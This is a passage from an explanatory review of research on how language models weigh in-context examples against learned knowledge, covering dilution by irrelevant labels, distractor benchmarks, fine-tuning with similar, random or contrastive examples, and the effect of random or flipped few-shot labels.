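| 4 | 0.25 | 1.01 |
| 7 | 0.98 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In the best case, similarity weighting nearly removes the harm from one irrelevant label, and with seven irrelevant labels the single relevant one still keeps half the weight. Replacing that last relevant label with an irrelevant one doubles the error. When sharpness is limited, however, adding enough irrelevant examples still dilutes the relevant one. With B at 1, one perfect match among 99 distant examples keeps 7% of the weight. With B at 9, the match has 403 times the weight of each distant example and keeps 80% of the total.

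In Proposition 1, an example is irrelevant if its label differs from the query's, regardless of its input. A near-copy of the query with a false label is therefore irrelevant, while an unrelated sentence that shares the query's label is relevant. The proposition applies to examples that are irrelevant in the ordinary sense only when their labels differ from the query's.

Under this definition, the upper limit can fail. The proof in the paper's appendix gives the relevant examples a total weight equal to their number, which is true only if each one is at distance zero from the query. A weaker condition, that every relevant example is at least as close as every irrelevant one, would also be enough, but the proposition states neither. For example, if one wrong label is at distance 0 and one right label is at distance 2, with the same constants as before, the wrong label gets 88% of the weight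 and the error is 1.76, although the formula caps it at 1.01. A near-copy of the query with a false label could produce this arrangement. The lower limit needs no such condition.

### When should the weights take over?

The in-context predictor has an error that more training can't remove as long as the context contains wrong labels, but the in-weights predictor keeps improving. For a query that has appeared N times in training, Chan and colleagues give the in-weights predictor's excess error, measured in the logarithmic loss used to train language models, as roughly (C − 1)/2 × log(N)/N, where C is the number of classes. With ten classes, that is about 0.21 after 100 appearances and 0.03 after 1,000. On the same scale, the in-context predictor's error is at least 0.03 when one of eight labels is wrong and at least 0.49 when seven are. When all eight are wrong, its loss is 6.9.

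So if the query's label is nearly certain, the weights should predict it better than a context with seven wrong labels within about a hundred appearances, while a context with one wrong label may remain the better predictor for a thousand. The ideal gate would switch from the context to the weights at those points. Chan and colleagues show that ordinary gradient-based training can approximate this gate, because the loss on each new training example gives some evidence of which predictor is better.

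The guarantee covers only prompts that recur in training, because the gate in the proof can learn a separate value of α for every distinct prompt. The model that copied the lactose sentence faced a kind of context that was rare or absent in its training. The values of α learned for other prompts may be wrong for that context unless the gate generalises suitably.

Chan and colleagues then trained real two-layer transformers on artificial data with ten classes, five of which supplied 90% of the queries. Each prompt contained one labelled example, which came from the query's class in 90% of training prompts. The number of training samples ranged from 64 to about a million. They tested the networks separately on relevant and irrelevant contexts, and also with shifted labels, so that a network had to use the example rather than its weights to answer correctly.

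The networks relied on a relevant example when they had few training samples and answered from their weights when they had many. This change took more samples for rare classes, so in between, one network could use its weights for common classes and its context for rare ones. A network that relies only on its context must fail when its one example has the wrong label. But in-weights learning eventually brought the error on ordinary queries close to zero, whether or not the context was relevant. Heavy noise in the inputs prevented this because the networks could not learn the classes well in their weights, so they kept depending on their examples.

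Another experiment, closer to the dilution calculation, put four examples in each prompt. Between one and four of them were relevant, meaning they came from the query's class. In-context learning was strongest when all four were relevant and weakened as the number fell. With only one, it never appeared, and the network learned to answer from its weights instead, even though every training context included a relevant example.

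Adding irrelevant examples during training pushed these networks towards ignoring the context, the reverse of over-trust. In the minimal transformer of Malu and colleagues, by contrast, training on contexts with one near example teaches the model to pick that example out. The difference seems to come from how hard it is to memorise the answers. When Chan and colleagues used handwritten characters, with 1,603 rare classes instead of five, in-context learning did appear for the rare classes with only one relevant example in four, though it was poor and faded with more data. A pretrained language model also starts with some ability to find the relevant example, which these networks had to learn from scratch.

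A small test suggests that language models, too, follow the prompt less often when they have memorised a competing answer more strongly. Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where a person lives. They then told the model that each person lived in the invented city of Kjheergg and asked again. The original model answered "Kjheergg" all eight times. The fine-tuned model did so four times, gave the memorised city twice and gave some other name twice. Eight prompts can show that the effect exists but are too few to measure its size.

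### Counting distractors in arithmetic problems

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, counted the irrelevant material in a large model's prompts, which none of the calculations or experiments above did. They used GSM-DC, a set of computer-generated arithmetic problems. A typical problem gives the number of supermarkets on one campus, sets the number of shops of a different kind at another site to one more than that, and asks for the second number. The generator can add statements about other campuses and shops without changing the solution.

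Yang and colleagues tested six models, including Grok-3-Beta and GPT-4.1, on problems that took two to five steps and contained 1 to 15 irrelevant statements. All six models got worse as more irrelevant statements were added. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one irrelevant statement to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Each condition had 100 problems, so these drops are much too large to be sampling noise.

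Step accuracy counts a solution as correct only if every equation is correct and uses only quantities the model has already defined, so a single error counts as complete failure. Accuracy on the final answer also declined but stayed relatively high, so users would have received the right number more often than the models' low headline scores suggest.

Yang and colleagues also fitted a power law in which the error rate is proportional to m^δ, where m is the number of irrelevant statements. For Grok-3-Beta, the exponent δ grew from 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step ones. The 0.49 is hard to reconcile with the accuracies. A fall in step accuracy from 43% to 19% raises the error rate from 57% to 81%. Over a fifteenfold increase in m, that corresponds to an exponent of about 0.13. An exponent of 0.49 would multiply the error by 3.8, taking it far beyond 100%, so it can't describe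 the raw step error over the whole range. It is safer to conclude only that distractors do more harm when the reasoning is longer.

The distractors in GSM-DC are statements in an arithmetic problem rather than labelled examples, and every prompt contained five worked examples. When a model fails on the test, it has typically used an unneeded quantity or made an arithmetic slip, neither of which is label averaging. The test resembles the third calculation in that the amount of irrelevant material grows while the amount of useful information stays fixed.

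### Newer models and labelled examples

A benchmark from November 2026 comes closer to labelled examples. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) placed one useful block of material among a growing number of distractor blocks. They kept the earlier distractors when adding more, so each longer prompt contained the shorter one. They tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families.

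In two of the three tasks, the blocks were word problems or chains of facts, and the final question made clear which block to use. In the analogy task, each block contained labelled examples, which were pairs of related words with short codes. A hidden rule changed the first code into the second by adding an exclamation mark, adding a hash sign or wrapping it in brackets. The model had to find the rule for a new pair, while the distractor blocks illustrated other rules.

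| Average accuracy of five models | 1 block | 5 blocks | 10 blocks | 20 blocks | 50 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 89.3% | 87.4% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 75.3% |
| Chains of facts | 93.3% | 96.2% | 93.8% | 90.8% | 78.6% |
| Analogies with labelled examples | 75.5% | 51.4% | 41.9% | 38.3% | not tested |

The analogy scores follow the shape of the dilution calculation, with the first few distractors causing most of the loss. The prompt named the three possible rules, so a model that guessed among them and applied its choice correctly would score about 33%. With 20 blocks, the average was only five points higher. Qwen3-14B scored 98% without distractors, which shows that it could apply the rules, but it fell to 50% when they were added.

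Gupta and colleagues also held the number of blocks fixed and made the distractors more similar to the useful block. Accuracy on analogies fell from 52.3% to 21.0%, well below chance, so the models were now following wrong rules. Part of this drop may come from the task itself. The similar distractors used the same relation between words as the useful block but a different rule, so little in the prompt indicated which rule the new pair should follow. Accuracy on chains of facts rose slightly when the distractors were more similar, because the names in the question still identified the right chain.

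Much stronger models can tolerate at least some kinds of distractor. In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated logic problems in which a model must decide whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. They added up to 20 rules that shared terms with the problem but did not affect the answer, with 576 problems at each level.

| Accuracy on logic problems | No distractor rules | 20 distractor rules |
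|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 98.1% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68.1% | 54.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 92.4% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 87.7% | 66.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 85.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 76.7% | 50.4% |

GPT-5.4 lost less than two points with reasoning switched on and 13 with it switched off. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost less than three points with reasoning and 22 without it. A model that writes out its reasoning can check which rules connect to the conclusion before it answers. But Qwen3-32B also reasoned and still lost 26 points, so the ability to reason at length is not enough to prevent a large drop.

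Other results from 2026 also show that reasoning protects only partly against distractors and takes more computation. In *DAGGER* (2026), which added distractors to maths problems, reasoning models still lost 14 to 20 points and used about five times as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) as standard models. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning grew longer and accuracy fell as distractors became more similar to the question. Longer distractors did not lengthen the reasoning, which suggests that similarity matters more than the amount of text.

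The best systems of mid-2026 hardly declined on the logic problems, so the steep decline in GSM-DC is not a fixed property of language models. But the logic problems contain no competing labels, and the test that did contain them used only small open models. How a frontier model responds to a growing number of irrelevant labelled examples is still unknown.

### Why a thousand examples can still help

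By contrast, *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy kept rising as prompts were filled with up to 2,000 labelled examples. The tests used five classification datasets with between 6 and 151 labels. When the number of randomly chosen examples increased from 10 to 1,000, a version of Llama 2 7B adapted to long prompts gained 36.8 points on average and 50.8 points on the dataset with the largest gain.

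By the definition in Proposition 1, almost all of those examples were irrelevant. One of the datasets, Banking-77, sorts customers' questions to a bank into 77 categories. If the categories are equally common, about 987 of 1,000 random examples have a different label from the correct one for a given query. A model that averaged the labels would do hardly better than chance, which is 1 in 77, and adding more examples would not help.

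In Banking-77, random sampling adds relevant examples along with irrelevant ones, so the proportion of relevant examples stays the same while the chance that the context contains at least one goes up. With 77 equally common labels, ten random examples have a 12% chance of including the query's label, a hundred have a 73% chance, and a thousand almost always include it. GSM-DC and the analogy task hold the useful material fixed and add only distractors.

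The error also depends on how predictions are scored. Suppose that an example with the query's label gets 7.4 times the weight of any other example, the largest ratio that Proposition 1 allows when B is 1. If the 77 labels are equally represented, the right label receives 8.9% of the total weight and each wrong label receives 1.2%. The predicted probabilities then have an error of about 1.8 out of 2, but the answer still counts as correct if only the most likely label is scored. Wrong labels therefore reduce accuracy less when they are spread over many classes than when they are all the same.

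This explanation requires the model to pick out relevant examples, and Bertsch and colleagues have evidence that it does. They split the examples into blocks and let each example attend only to nearby examples in its block, while the query could still attend to all of them. On Banking-77, blocks of 50 examples were enough to recover 95% of the normal accuracy. Adding more blocks greatly raised accuracy, even though the model processed each example no better than before. The benefit seems to come from having more examples to choose from. If the model were combining all the examples into a single, refined understanding of the task, limiting attention between them should have lowered accuracy much more.

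The comparison with a search system fits this account. With one example in the prompt, choosing it with BM25, which ranks texts by shared words, beat random choice on Banking-77 by 51.5 points. With 1,500 examples, the advantage was 4.9 points. A random selection that large already contains good matches, and attention can do most of the selecting that BM25 did.

The BM25 runs also come close to a direct test of dilution. Once the search had used up all examples that shared words with the query, Bertsch and colleagues filled the remaining places at random. Accuracy mostly held steady or improved slightly. On TREC, a dataset of questions with six labels, the original Llama 2 ended 5 points below its best score, but most of the other declines from peak accuracy were under 3 points. Weighting every example equally would have reduced accuracy far more, so these models were clearly weighting some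 examples more than others.

More examples also bring diminishing returns. Two much larger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, improved early on a dataset with 151 labels and then levelled off. Some of their improvement came from learning which labels were allowed. The choice of datasets favours the positive result too, because Bertsch and colleagues left out tasks on which accuracy stayed near zero or fell between one and ten examples. Every example came from the same task as its query, so even a poor match showed the model what kind of input to expect and which labels existed. An unrelated example in the Lithuanian prompt offered much less, because its label was not a possible answer.

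## How does the choice of examples during fine-tuning affect copying?

From their analysis of small transformers, Malu and colleagues predict that how much a model later trusts its prompt depends on which examples it saw during fine-tuning. They tested this on real language models by changing how they chose the examples that came before each training query, while keeping the tasks and the pool of training pairs the same.

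### Four ways to train a translator

Malu and colleagues fine-tuned four open models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The main task was translation from English into German, Hindi, Lithuanian and Tamil, with 50,000 training pairs for each language. For each language, they tested every model on 1,012 general sentences and on 500 sentences from a specialised field (medicine for German and Lithuanian, law for Hindi and religion for Tamil). This gave 32 configurations in total.

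They compared four kinds of training:

- With no examples, the model saw only the sentence to translate.
- With random examples, the context held pairs drawn at random from the training pool.
- With similar examples, a search filled the context with the pairs whose English side was closest to the query. Malu and colleagues kept only those training queries whose examples had an average similarity above 0.5.
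- With contrastive contexts, their own method, the model saw a mixture of random pairs, retrieved pairs and a few near-copies of the query.

In the last three, k varied at random from 0 to 5. If all six values were equally likely, about one training query in six had no examples, even in the similar-example training. That model therefore had some practice translating without examples. But it rarely saw contexts full of unhelpful examples, and it couldn't learn to disregard bad examples from queries that had no examples at all.

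The test contexts ranged from sets of unrelated examples to sets that included a paraphrase of the query with the correct translation. The paraphrase simulates a user's correction that has been added to the pool. Malu and colleagues scored the translations with COMET, a trained model that rates a translation against a reference. They plotted this score, which they call accuracy, against the similarity between the query and the closest example in its context. Similarity ranges from 0 to 1, with values below 0.33 counted as low and values above 0.67 as high.

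| Examples during training | Closest test example has low similarity | Closest test example has high similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | Better than the untuned model | Worse than the untuned model in almost all configurations |
| Random | Better than training with similar examples | Worst of the four |
| Similar | Worst of the four | Behind contrastive training, and less able than the untuned model to use a close match |
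| Contrastive | Competitive with the best | Among the best |

When a model was fine-tuned with random examples, its accuracy barely changed as the examples in the prompt became more similar to the test input. It did almost as well with an unrelated context as with one that contained the right answer. Fine-tuning without examples also reduced a model's ability to use a close match, but fine-tuning with random examples, which were nearly always useless, reduced it more.

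When no close neighbour was available, the model trained with similar examples translated worse than all the other fine-tuned models, including the one trained without any examples. The theory of the training regimes predicts this, but some of the gap may come from missing data rather than over-trust. Malu and colleagues dropped training queries with poor matches, which left this model with fewer distinct sentences to learn from, and the dropped sentences were the ones most like the low-similarity test cases.

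### When retrieval finds nothing similar

Malu and colleagues also studied Text-to-SQL, where a model turns a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. They trained on the BIRD benchmark and tested on eleven databases. Unlike in the earlier results, training with similar examples did not reduce accuracy at low similarity. Training with random examples again did worse than training with no examples when the test context held a close match, and contrastive training was the most accurate at every level of similarity.

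They attribute this to the small pool of labelled questions, which made the "similar" contexts nearly random for many queries. That fits the view that retrieval is harmless in itself and that the damage comes from contexts that are always relevant. It also means the same fine-tuning recipe can be safe with a sparse pool of examples but become risky as the pool grows.

Multilingual semantic parsing, which converts everyday requests into formal commands that software can carry out, showed the same pattern as translation. In tests in Spanish, German and French, models fine-tuned with similar examples lost accuracy when the prompt's examples had low or medium similarity to the request, and models fine-tuned with random examples lost accuracy when that similarity was high.

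The results from an artificial task with letter sequences are harder to reconcile with the others. The model had to reorder an input's symbols by a hidden rule and write a short string for each one, following a fixed random process for that symbol. It had only 200 training sequences. Training with similar examples worked best at low and medium similarity, with contrastive training second, and the two swapped places at high similarity. Training with random examples made the model perform worse than the untuned one at every similarity level.

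Malu and colleagues think the untuned model did comparatively well by copying blindly. If an example has some of the same symbols in the same positions as the query, copying its whole output gets part of the answer right. All the examples also follow the same hidden reordering, so one that shares few symbols with the query can still be informative. A "low similarity" example in this task is therefore still somewhat relevant, whereas an unrelated sentence gives a translator very little help.

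### Three probes for three habits

Because accuracy alone can't show why a model failed, Malu and colleagues also tracked three other scores during training, each averaged over many queries. In the formulas below, ŷ(C) is the model's output with context C, and ŷ(∅) is its zero-shot output. K measures the similarity of two inputs, and sim measures the similarity of two outputs.

**In-weights score** = sim(ŷ(C), ŷ(∅)), where C contains random examples.

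A high score means that unrelated examples hardly change the output. The score measures stability, not quality, so a model that translates equally badly with and without examples also scores well.

The in-context score, Σ K(x\*, xⱼ) · sim(ŷ(C), yⱼ) / Σ K(x\*, xⱼ), is the average similarity between the model's answer ŷ(C) and each example's answer yⱼ, weighted by K(x\*, xⱼ), where x\* is the query and xⱼ is the example's input. The context C contains one paraphrase of the query with the correct answer, and the other examples are random.

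This score compares the output with every label in the context but gives the most weight to the label whose input is closest to the query. Suppose the paraphrase has a similarity of 0.9 to the query, two random examples have 0.1 each, and any two different labels have an output similarity of 0.3. A model that reproduces the paraphrase's label scores (0.9 + 0.03 + 0.03)/1.1, or 0.87, while one that reproduces a random example's label scores 0.36. But the paraphrase's label is also the right answer, so a model that translates well from its weights gets a good in-context score without using the examples.

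The **copy score** is measured on the same kind of context, but with its labels shuffled. If C is this shuffled context, the score is the highest similarity, sim(ŷ(C), yᵢ), between the model's output and any label except the one next to the paraphrase.

Suppose the context has three examples. Before the shuffle, x₁ has the label y₁, the paraphrase x₂ has the correct answer y\*, and x₃ has y₃. The shuffle moves every label to a different input, so that x₁ has y\*, the paraphrase has y₃, and x₃ has y₁. A model that matches inputs will output y₃, which is a wrong translation but the correct reading of this context. The copy score measures overlap only with y\* and y₁, so this model scores near zero, since unrelated sentences share few words. A model that copies y₁ gets the maximum score, and one that picks any of the three labels at random gets the maximum two times out of three.

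Malu and colleagues used COMET to measure outputs for the first two probes and BLEU for the copy score. BLEU detects verbatim copying better because it counts shared words and phrases.

| Examples during training | In-weights score | In-context score | Copy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Rises steadily | Falls steadily | Falls |
| Similar | Clearly lower than the other two | Steady or rising | Higher than the other two |
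| Contrastive | Rises, slightly behind random | Steady or rising | Falls |

The low in-weights score after training with similar examples could come from weaker in-weights learning or from distraction by irrelevant examples. Malu and colleagues don't determine which, and the probe can't distinguish them because it only compares the model's outputs with each other. It would help to compare the model's zero-shot accuracy with that of a model trained without in-context examples, since a zero-shot prompt contains no examples to distract the model.

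The copy score also has a flaw. After the shuffle, the correct answer y\* sits next to an unrelated input. A model that ignores its context and translates the query well will still share some words with y\*, which raises its copy score. This should inflate the score most for the model trained with random examples, yet that model's copy score fell during training. The difference between it and the model trained with similar examples is therefore probably real.

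Malu and colleagues describe the rise in copying as mild and call the copy probe a stress test. Few ordinary prompts pair a near-copy of the query with an unrelated answer, so the score doesn't measure how often a user would meet an error like the copied lactose sentence. The drop in accuracy when no close neighbour exists is better supported than the rise in copying, and copying is probably only part of the reason for it.

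### How contrastive sampling works

The contrastive method builds its training contexts in four steps:

1. Draw k at random from 0 to 5.
2. Fill the context from one of two sources. The setting p determines the split between them. At p = 0.5, half the contexts use the pairs most similar to the query and half use random pairs.
3. Mix in synthetic near-copies of the query at a rate set by ε, which is 0.1. A near-copy is a paraphrase of the query together with its answer.
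4. Train the model to produce the query's label after this context.

For translation, a small Gemini model wrote the paraphrases, with instructions to change the wording but ensure that the new sentence could have the same translation. The paraphrase can then be paired with the query's own label. Copying that label is correct, so the model learns from the near-copy which label to copy.

Text-to-SQL needed a different kind of near-copy. A language model changed only the constants in the SQL query, then wrote a question to match. If the training question is whether molecule TR183 causes cancer, the near-copy is the same question about KAC16. If the model being fine-tuned copied this example's query word for word, it would look up the wrong molecule. It has to reuse the query's structure with the right name, which is closer to how a person would use a worked example.

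Varying p and ε between 0.1 and 0.5 made little difference to the results, and neither did replacing the paraphrasing model with a stronger Gemini model or the open Qwen 2.5 7B. The method therefore doesn't depend on an expensive paraphrasing model.

### Which ingredient does the work?

When Malu and colleagues removed only the synthetic near-copies from training (ε = 0), accuracy fell on test queries whose context held a very close match. Removing only the retrieved pairs (p = 0) lowered accuracy at medium similarity. A model seems to learn to use the degrees of similarity present in its training examples, and training at one level doesn't fully carry over to the next.

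The near-copies might also have helped simply by adding data. To check this, Malu and colleagues added paraphrases of all the training queries to the pool and trained with similar examples as before, so the search found a paraphrase for every query. The model did well on close matches, but its accuracy at low similarity collapsed, even though occasional paraphrases had helped. Of all the experiments in the paper, this one most clearly supports the idea that models learn to over-trust examples when the examples are always relevant, because the extra data should, if anything, have made the model better.

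The evidence for contrast within a single context is weaker. Malu and colleagues compared their method with the plain mix of all-random and all-similar contexts, which lacks this contrast. Models trained on the mix did as well at low and medium similarity and worse only at high similarity, where they had no paraphrases to learn from. When Malu and colleagues removed the paraphrases from their own method too, the two methods performed equally at every similarity level.

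Without paraphrases, the two methods tie, which is not very surprising because both use random pairs and retrieved pairs. This means that the measured advantage comes from the paraphrases, and that the separate benefit of contrast within a context is supported more by argument than by evidence. Someone fine-tuning a model who doesn't want to generate paraphrases would get most of the gain by mixing random and retrieved contexts.

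The experiments used at most five examples and did not cover classification, dialogue or long reasoning. Every test used the task the model was trained on. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) analysed simplified transformers with linear attention and found that adding a few-shot objective to fine-tuning improves in-context learning mainly on the target task and weakens it on tasks outside the training. Other tasks are therefore worth testing, because a model that has learned how far to trust translation examples may have become worse at learning anything else from a prompt.

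### The same trade-off with passages of text

A separate group, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), found a similar trade-off in *Information Abundance Paradox*, using documents instead of labelled pairs. They fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Eight documents came before every training question. In different runs, none, four or all eight came from the question's field, and the rest came from the other fields. The context therefore stayed about the same length, and only its relevance changed.

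The models were tested with documents that supported the right answer, with documents that supported a wrong one, and with no documents. More on-topic documents in training led to higher accuracy with supporting documents. Across model sizes and fields, they also led to lower accuracy without documents and more errors with misleading ones. Distracting context can't explain the drop without documents, so the drop suggests that the models had learned less in their weights, which the in-weights probe of Malu and colleagues could not establish. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues likewise found that models tuned with context depend more on it and store and use less knowledge in their weights.

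However, relevant contexts do not always have this effect. Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained very small models from scratch on four artificial tasks, with varying numbers of labelled examples in the context. They tested each model with examples that followed the true rule and with examples that consistently followed a wrong one, such as leaving a bit unchanged when the task was to flip it. On bit and string operations, the more examples the training contexts contained, the more the models depended on the examples at test time. The number of examples made no difference on arithmetic modulo 10, and on a letter-shifting cipher it mattered only at the longest context.

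The average size of the training gradients shrank as examples were added in the first two tasks, but not in the other two. Uzunoglu and colleagues take this as a sign that the examples made an easier solution available. If they are right, relevant examples cause over-trust when using them is easier than learning the task. When working out the rule from examples is as hard as memorising it, relying on them gives a model little advantage. Gradient size is only a rough measure of difficulty, so this is a plausible interpretation of results from four small tasks.

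They also found that the models' reliance on context depends on which weights the training updates. Tuning only the attention layers helped the models use supporting documents but made them more vulnerable to misleading ones. Tuning only the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and which researchers often link to stored knowledge, made the models perform better without documents. Malu and colleagues had updated only attention weights in their main experiments, which could have exaggerated the reliance on context. When they repeated the comparison with feed-forward layers included, accuracy rose overall and the ranking of the training methods stayed the same, so the choice of examples matters in both cases.

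### Fine-tuning that makes models ignore their context

Ordinary instruction tuning, which trains a model on a broad collection of requests and good responses, can also teach it to disregard its prompt, much as random examples do. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) measured this effect by giving models passages that contradicted what they had learned in pretraining and counting how often the answer followed the passage. For Llama 2 7B, this rate rose from 30% to 60% early in instruction tuning and then fell to about 35%. Scores on standard benchmarks kept improving long after the decline began, so a developer who watched only those scores would not have noticed it.

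Goyal and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the decline. They removed every training example that named a country or a capital, then tested the models on made-up claims about capital cities, and the decline remained. It also remained when they trained only on examples that came with a context, about 30% of the original set. It occurred even after training on SQuAD, a reading test in which every answer appears word for word in the passage.

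The decline came from examples whose context repeats what the model already knows. If a passage says that Einstein loved playing the violin and the question asks which instrument he played, the model can answer from the passage or from memory. If the passage is about an unknown Emmy, the model needs the passage to answer. Early in training, examples like Emmy's produce the largest errors, so the model learns to rely on the context. Once it handles those, the remaining improvement comes from examples like Einstein's, where the model can reduce its error by relying on memory. When Goyal and colleagues removed the quarter of the examples that the model found easiest to answer without context, the decline almost disappeared.

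This result may be consistent with that of Malu and colleagues, even though training on relevant contexts led to too little trust in the context in one case and too much in the other. In both, the model could get the right answer from either the context or its weights, so the training data did not determine which it should use. The difference is probably which source gave better answers at the start of training. A model that already knows about Einstein can answer well from its weights, while one still learning Lithuanian can reduce its error faster by using a similar sentence and its translation. This explanation combines two sets of experiments that differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested it by varying prior knowledge and the similarity of examples together.

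Adding more data that favours the context worked only narrowly. Goyal and colleagues added passages with altered facts, equal to 10% of the original data, to one instruction-tuning dataset. The model then followed altered biographies more often, but it was no more likely to change the ending of a famous quotation when told to. Training on passages that contradict the model's knowledge also reduced its accuracy on SQuAD, where the passages agree with that knowledge, from 76% to 62%.

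Instruction data may also contain too few examples that require the model to use the context. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* scored conversations in three common datasets by how much each response depended on what the user supplied, and found that few depended on it strongly. Marking those few conversations during training improved the models' performance on tasks that required reading the prompt. The more such conversations a dataset had, the more the marker helped on harder tasks.

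A fine-tuned model that seems to trust its context less may distrust only some kinds of context. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in three model families and found that the tuned versions were much less likely to accept a false statement inserted without any support. They were sceptical only of short, unsupported contradictions, and they also declined more often to give either of the competing answers. Users usually want a model to reject an unsupported falsehood, so following the context less often is not always a defect.

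### Why random examples can still work well

A large Google DeepMind study, *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025), also seems at first to conflict with the poor results from random examples. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 models with randomly chosen examples in the prompt and used random examples again at test time. On 23 difficult tasks, most with 150 labelled examples available for training, this method outperformed both ordinary fine-tuning and prompting an unchanged model.

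| Average accuracy on 23 tasks | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 37.6% | 56.6% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuning without examples | 50.7% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Fine-tuning with random examples | 67.5% | 78.7% | 81.8% |

The two studies measured different things. Bornschein and colleagues report averages over random contexts without breaking them down by similarity, so a model that had lost the ability to exploit a near-copy would score only slightly worse in their tests. Their random examples were also useful, since each came from the query's own task, as in the long-prompt tests of Bertsch and colleagues, and the prompts usually had no instructions. In a trial on eight of the tasks, the first example brought most of the gain and the benefit levelled off at around five, as one would expect if the examples mainly identified the task.

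The amount of training may matter too. In Malu and colleagues' experiments, models trained with random examples had 50,000 sentence pairs to learn from, and their in-context score fell steadily as training went on. A few passes over 150 examples may end before much of that decline happens.

Bornschein and colleagues also trained on every label in the prompt, not just the last one. The first label in each sequence had no examples before it, the next had one, and so on. Each sequence therefore included some zero-shot practice, which should protect in-weights learning. Training on every label also complicates the comparison, because prompts with more examples gave the model more answers to learn from, which may explain part of the improvement. In translation, where the two studies overlap, the advantage was small. With about a thousand sentence pairs, fine-tuning with random examples gave only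 slightly better translations from English into Kurdish than prompting alone, and both kinds of fine-tuning made translations from Kurdish into English slightly worse.

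## When do ordinary few-shot prompts mislead a model?

People who put examples in a prompt usually haven't fine-tuned the model to use them, so they rely on what it learned about using examples in general training. Early studies of such prompts seemed to contradict each other. One found that wrong labels hardly matter, while another found that large models follow wrong labels so closely that they score far below chance.

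### Random labels and flipped labels

In 2022, Min and colleagues tested six models, the largest of which was GPT-3, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 examples in each prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even with every label wrong, GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, kept 97% of the benefit of correct examples in multiple choice, but its classification score fell by nearly 10 points.

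Accuracy fell further when Min and colleagues kept the set of labels but replaced the inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection. The drop was 3 to 16 points in most of the comparisons, and in one of them GPT-J did worse on multiple choice than it had with no examples.

A year later, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* tested models on prompts with every example's label reversed, so "positive" became "negative" and vice versa. The test answers kept their ordinary labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score about 0%, and one that ignored them would keep its usual score. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while small models' scores changed much less. (A Google blog post with the same title gives these figures for code-davinci-002.)

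Two differences between the experiments explain much of the conflict. The first is the labels. On a task with two labels, random labels are right about half the time and follow no rule, while flipped labels follow a perfectly consistent one. The second is the models. The largest model that Min and colleagues tested was a GPT-3 model, and the GPT-3 models in the later experiment didn't reverse their answers either. Their accuracy with flipped labels fell to the level of guessing but never below it.

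The score of 22.5% shows how far examples can override what a model learned in training, but following those examples is over-trust only if the user wanted the ordinary labels.

### What accuracy hides

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated both experiments on nine tasks with the Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models. They tested every number of examples that would fit in the prompt and recorded each model's accuracy and the probability it gave to the correct label.

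When a task has two labels, random labels in the examples can reduce the probability of the correct answer from 95% to 57% without changing accuracy, because the correct answer is still the more likely one. Kossen and colleagues found drops of about this size. For Llama 2 70B on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, random labels lowered the average log likelihood of the correct label by 0.51, which is equivalent to multiplying its probability by about 0.6. On news topics, the drop was 0.80, or a factor of 0.45. Falcon 7B also gave the correct label a lower likelihood on SST-2, but its accuracy hardly changed.

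Kossen and colleagues give four reasons why the earlier study found so little harm from random labels. It did not measure probabilities. It mostly used 16 examples, and random labels do more harm when there are more examples. Only one of its models had more than 20 billion parameters, and random labels affect larger models more. On some tasks, the models may have been close to guessing anyway, so random labels could not make them much worse.

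They also disagree with the claim that only large models follow flipped labels. In their tests, small models learned them too, at least in part. But every model's certainty levelled off below the level it reached with ordinary labels, even when examples filled the prompt. An instruction explaining the flip helped only at first. So examples change a model's predictions but don't fully displace what it learned in training.

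Researchers still disagree about how a model's size affects its ability to learn flipped labels from a prompt. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), subtitled "Why Small LLMs Cannot Flip Their Labels", tested this on sentiment and on whether one sentence follows from another. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with little more than a billion parameters could learn flipped labels on tasks such as detecting hate speech.

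Random labels still show every possible answer, which may also have protected the models. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, instead labeled all eight examples "cat" and gave the models a query that described a dog. Six small base models without instruction tuning chose "dog" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples included both labels. Qwen3-8B chose "dog" 42% of the time when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but never when all eight were.

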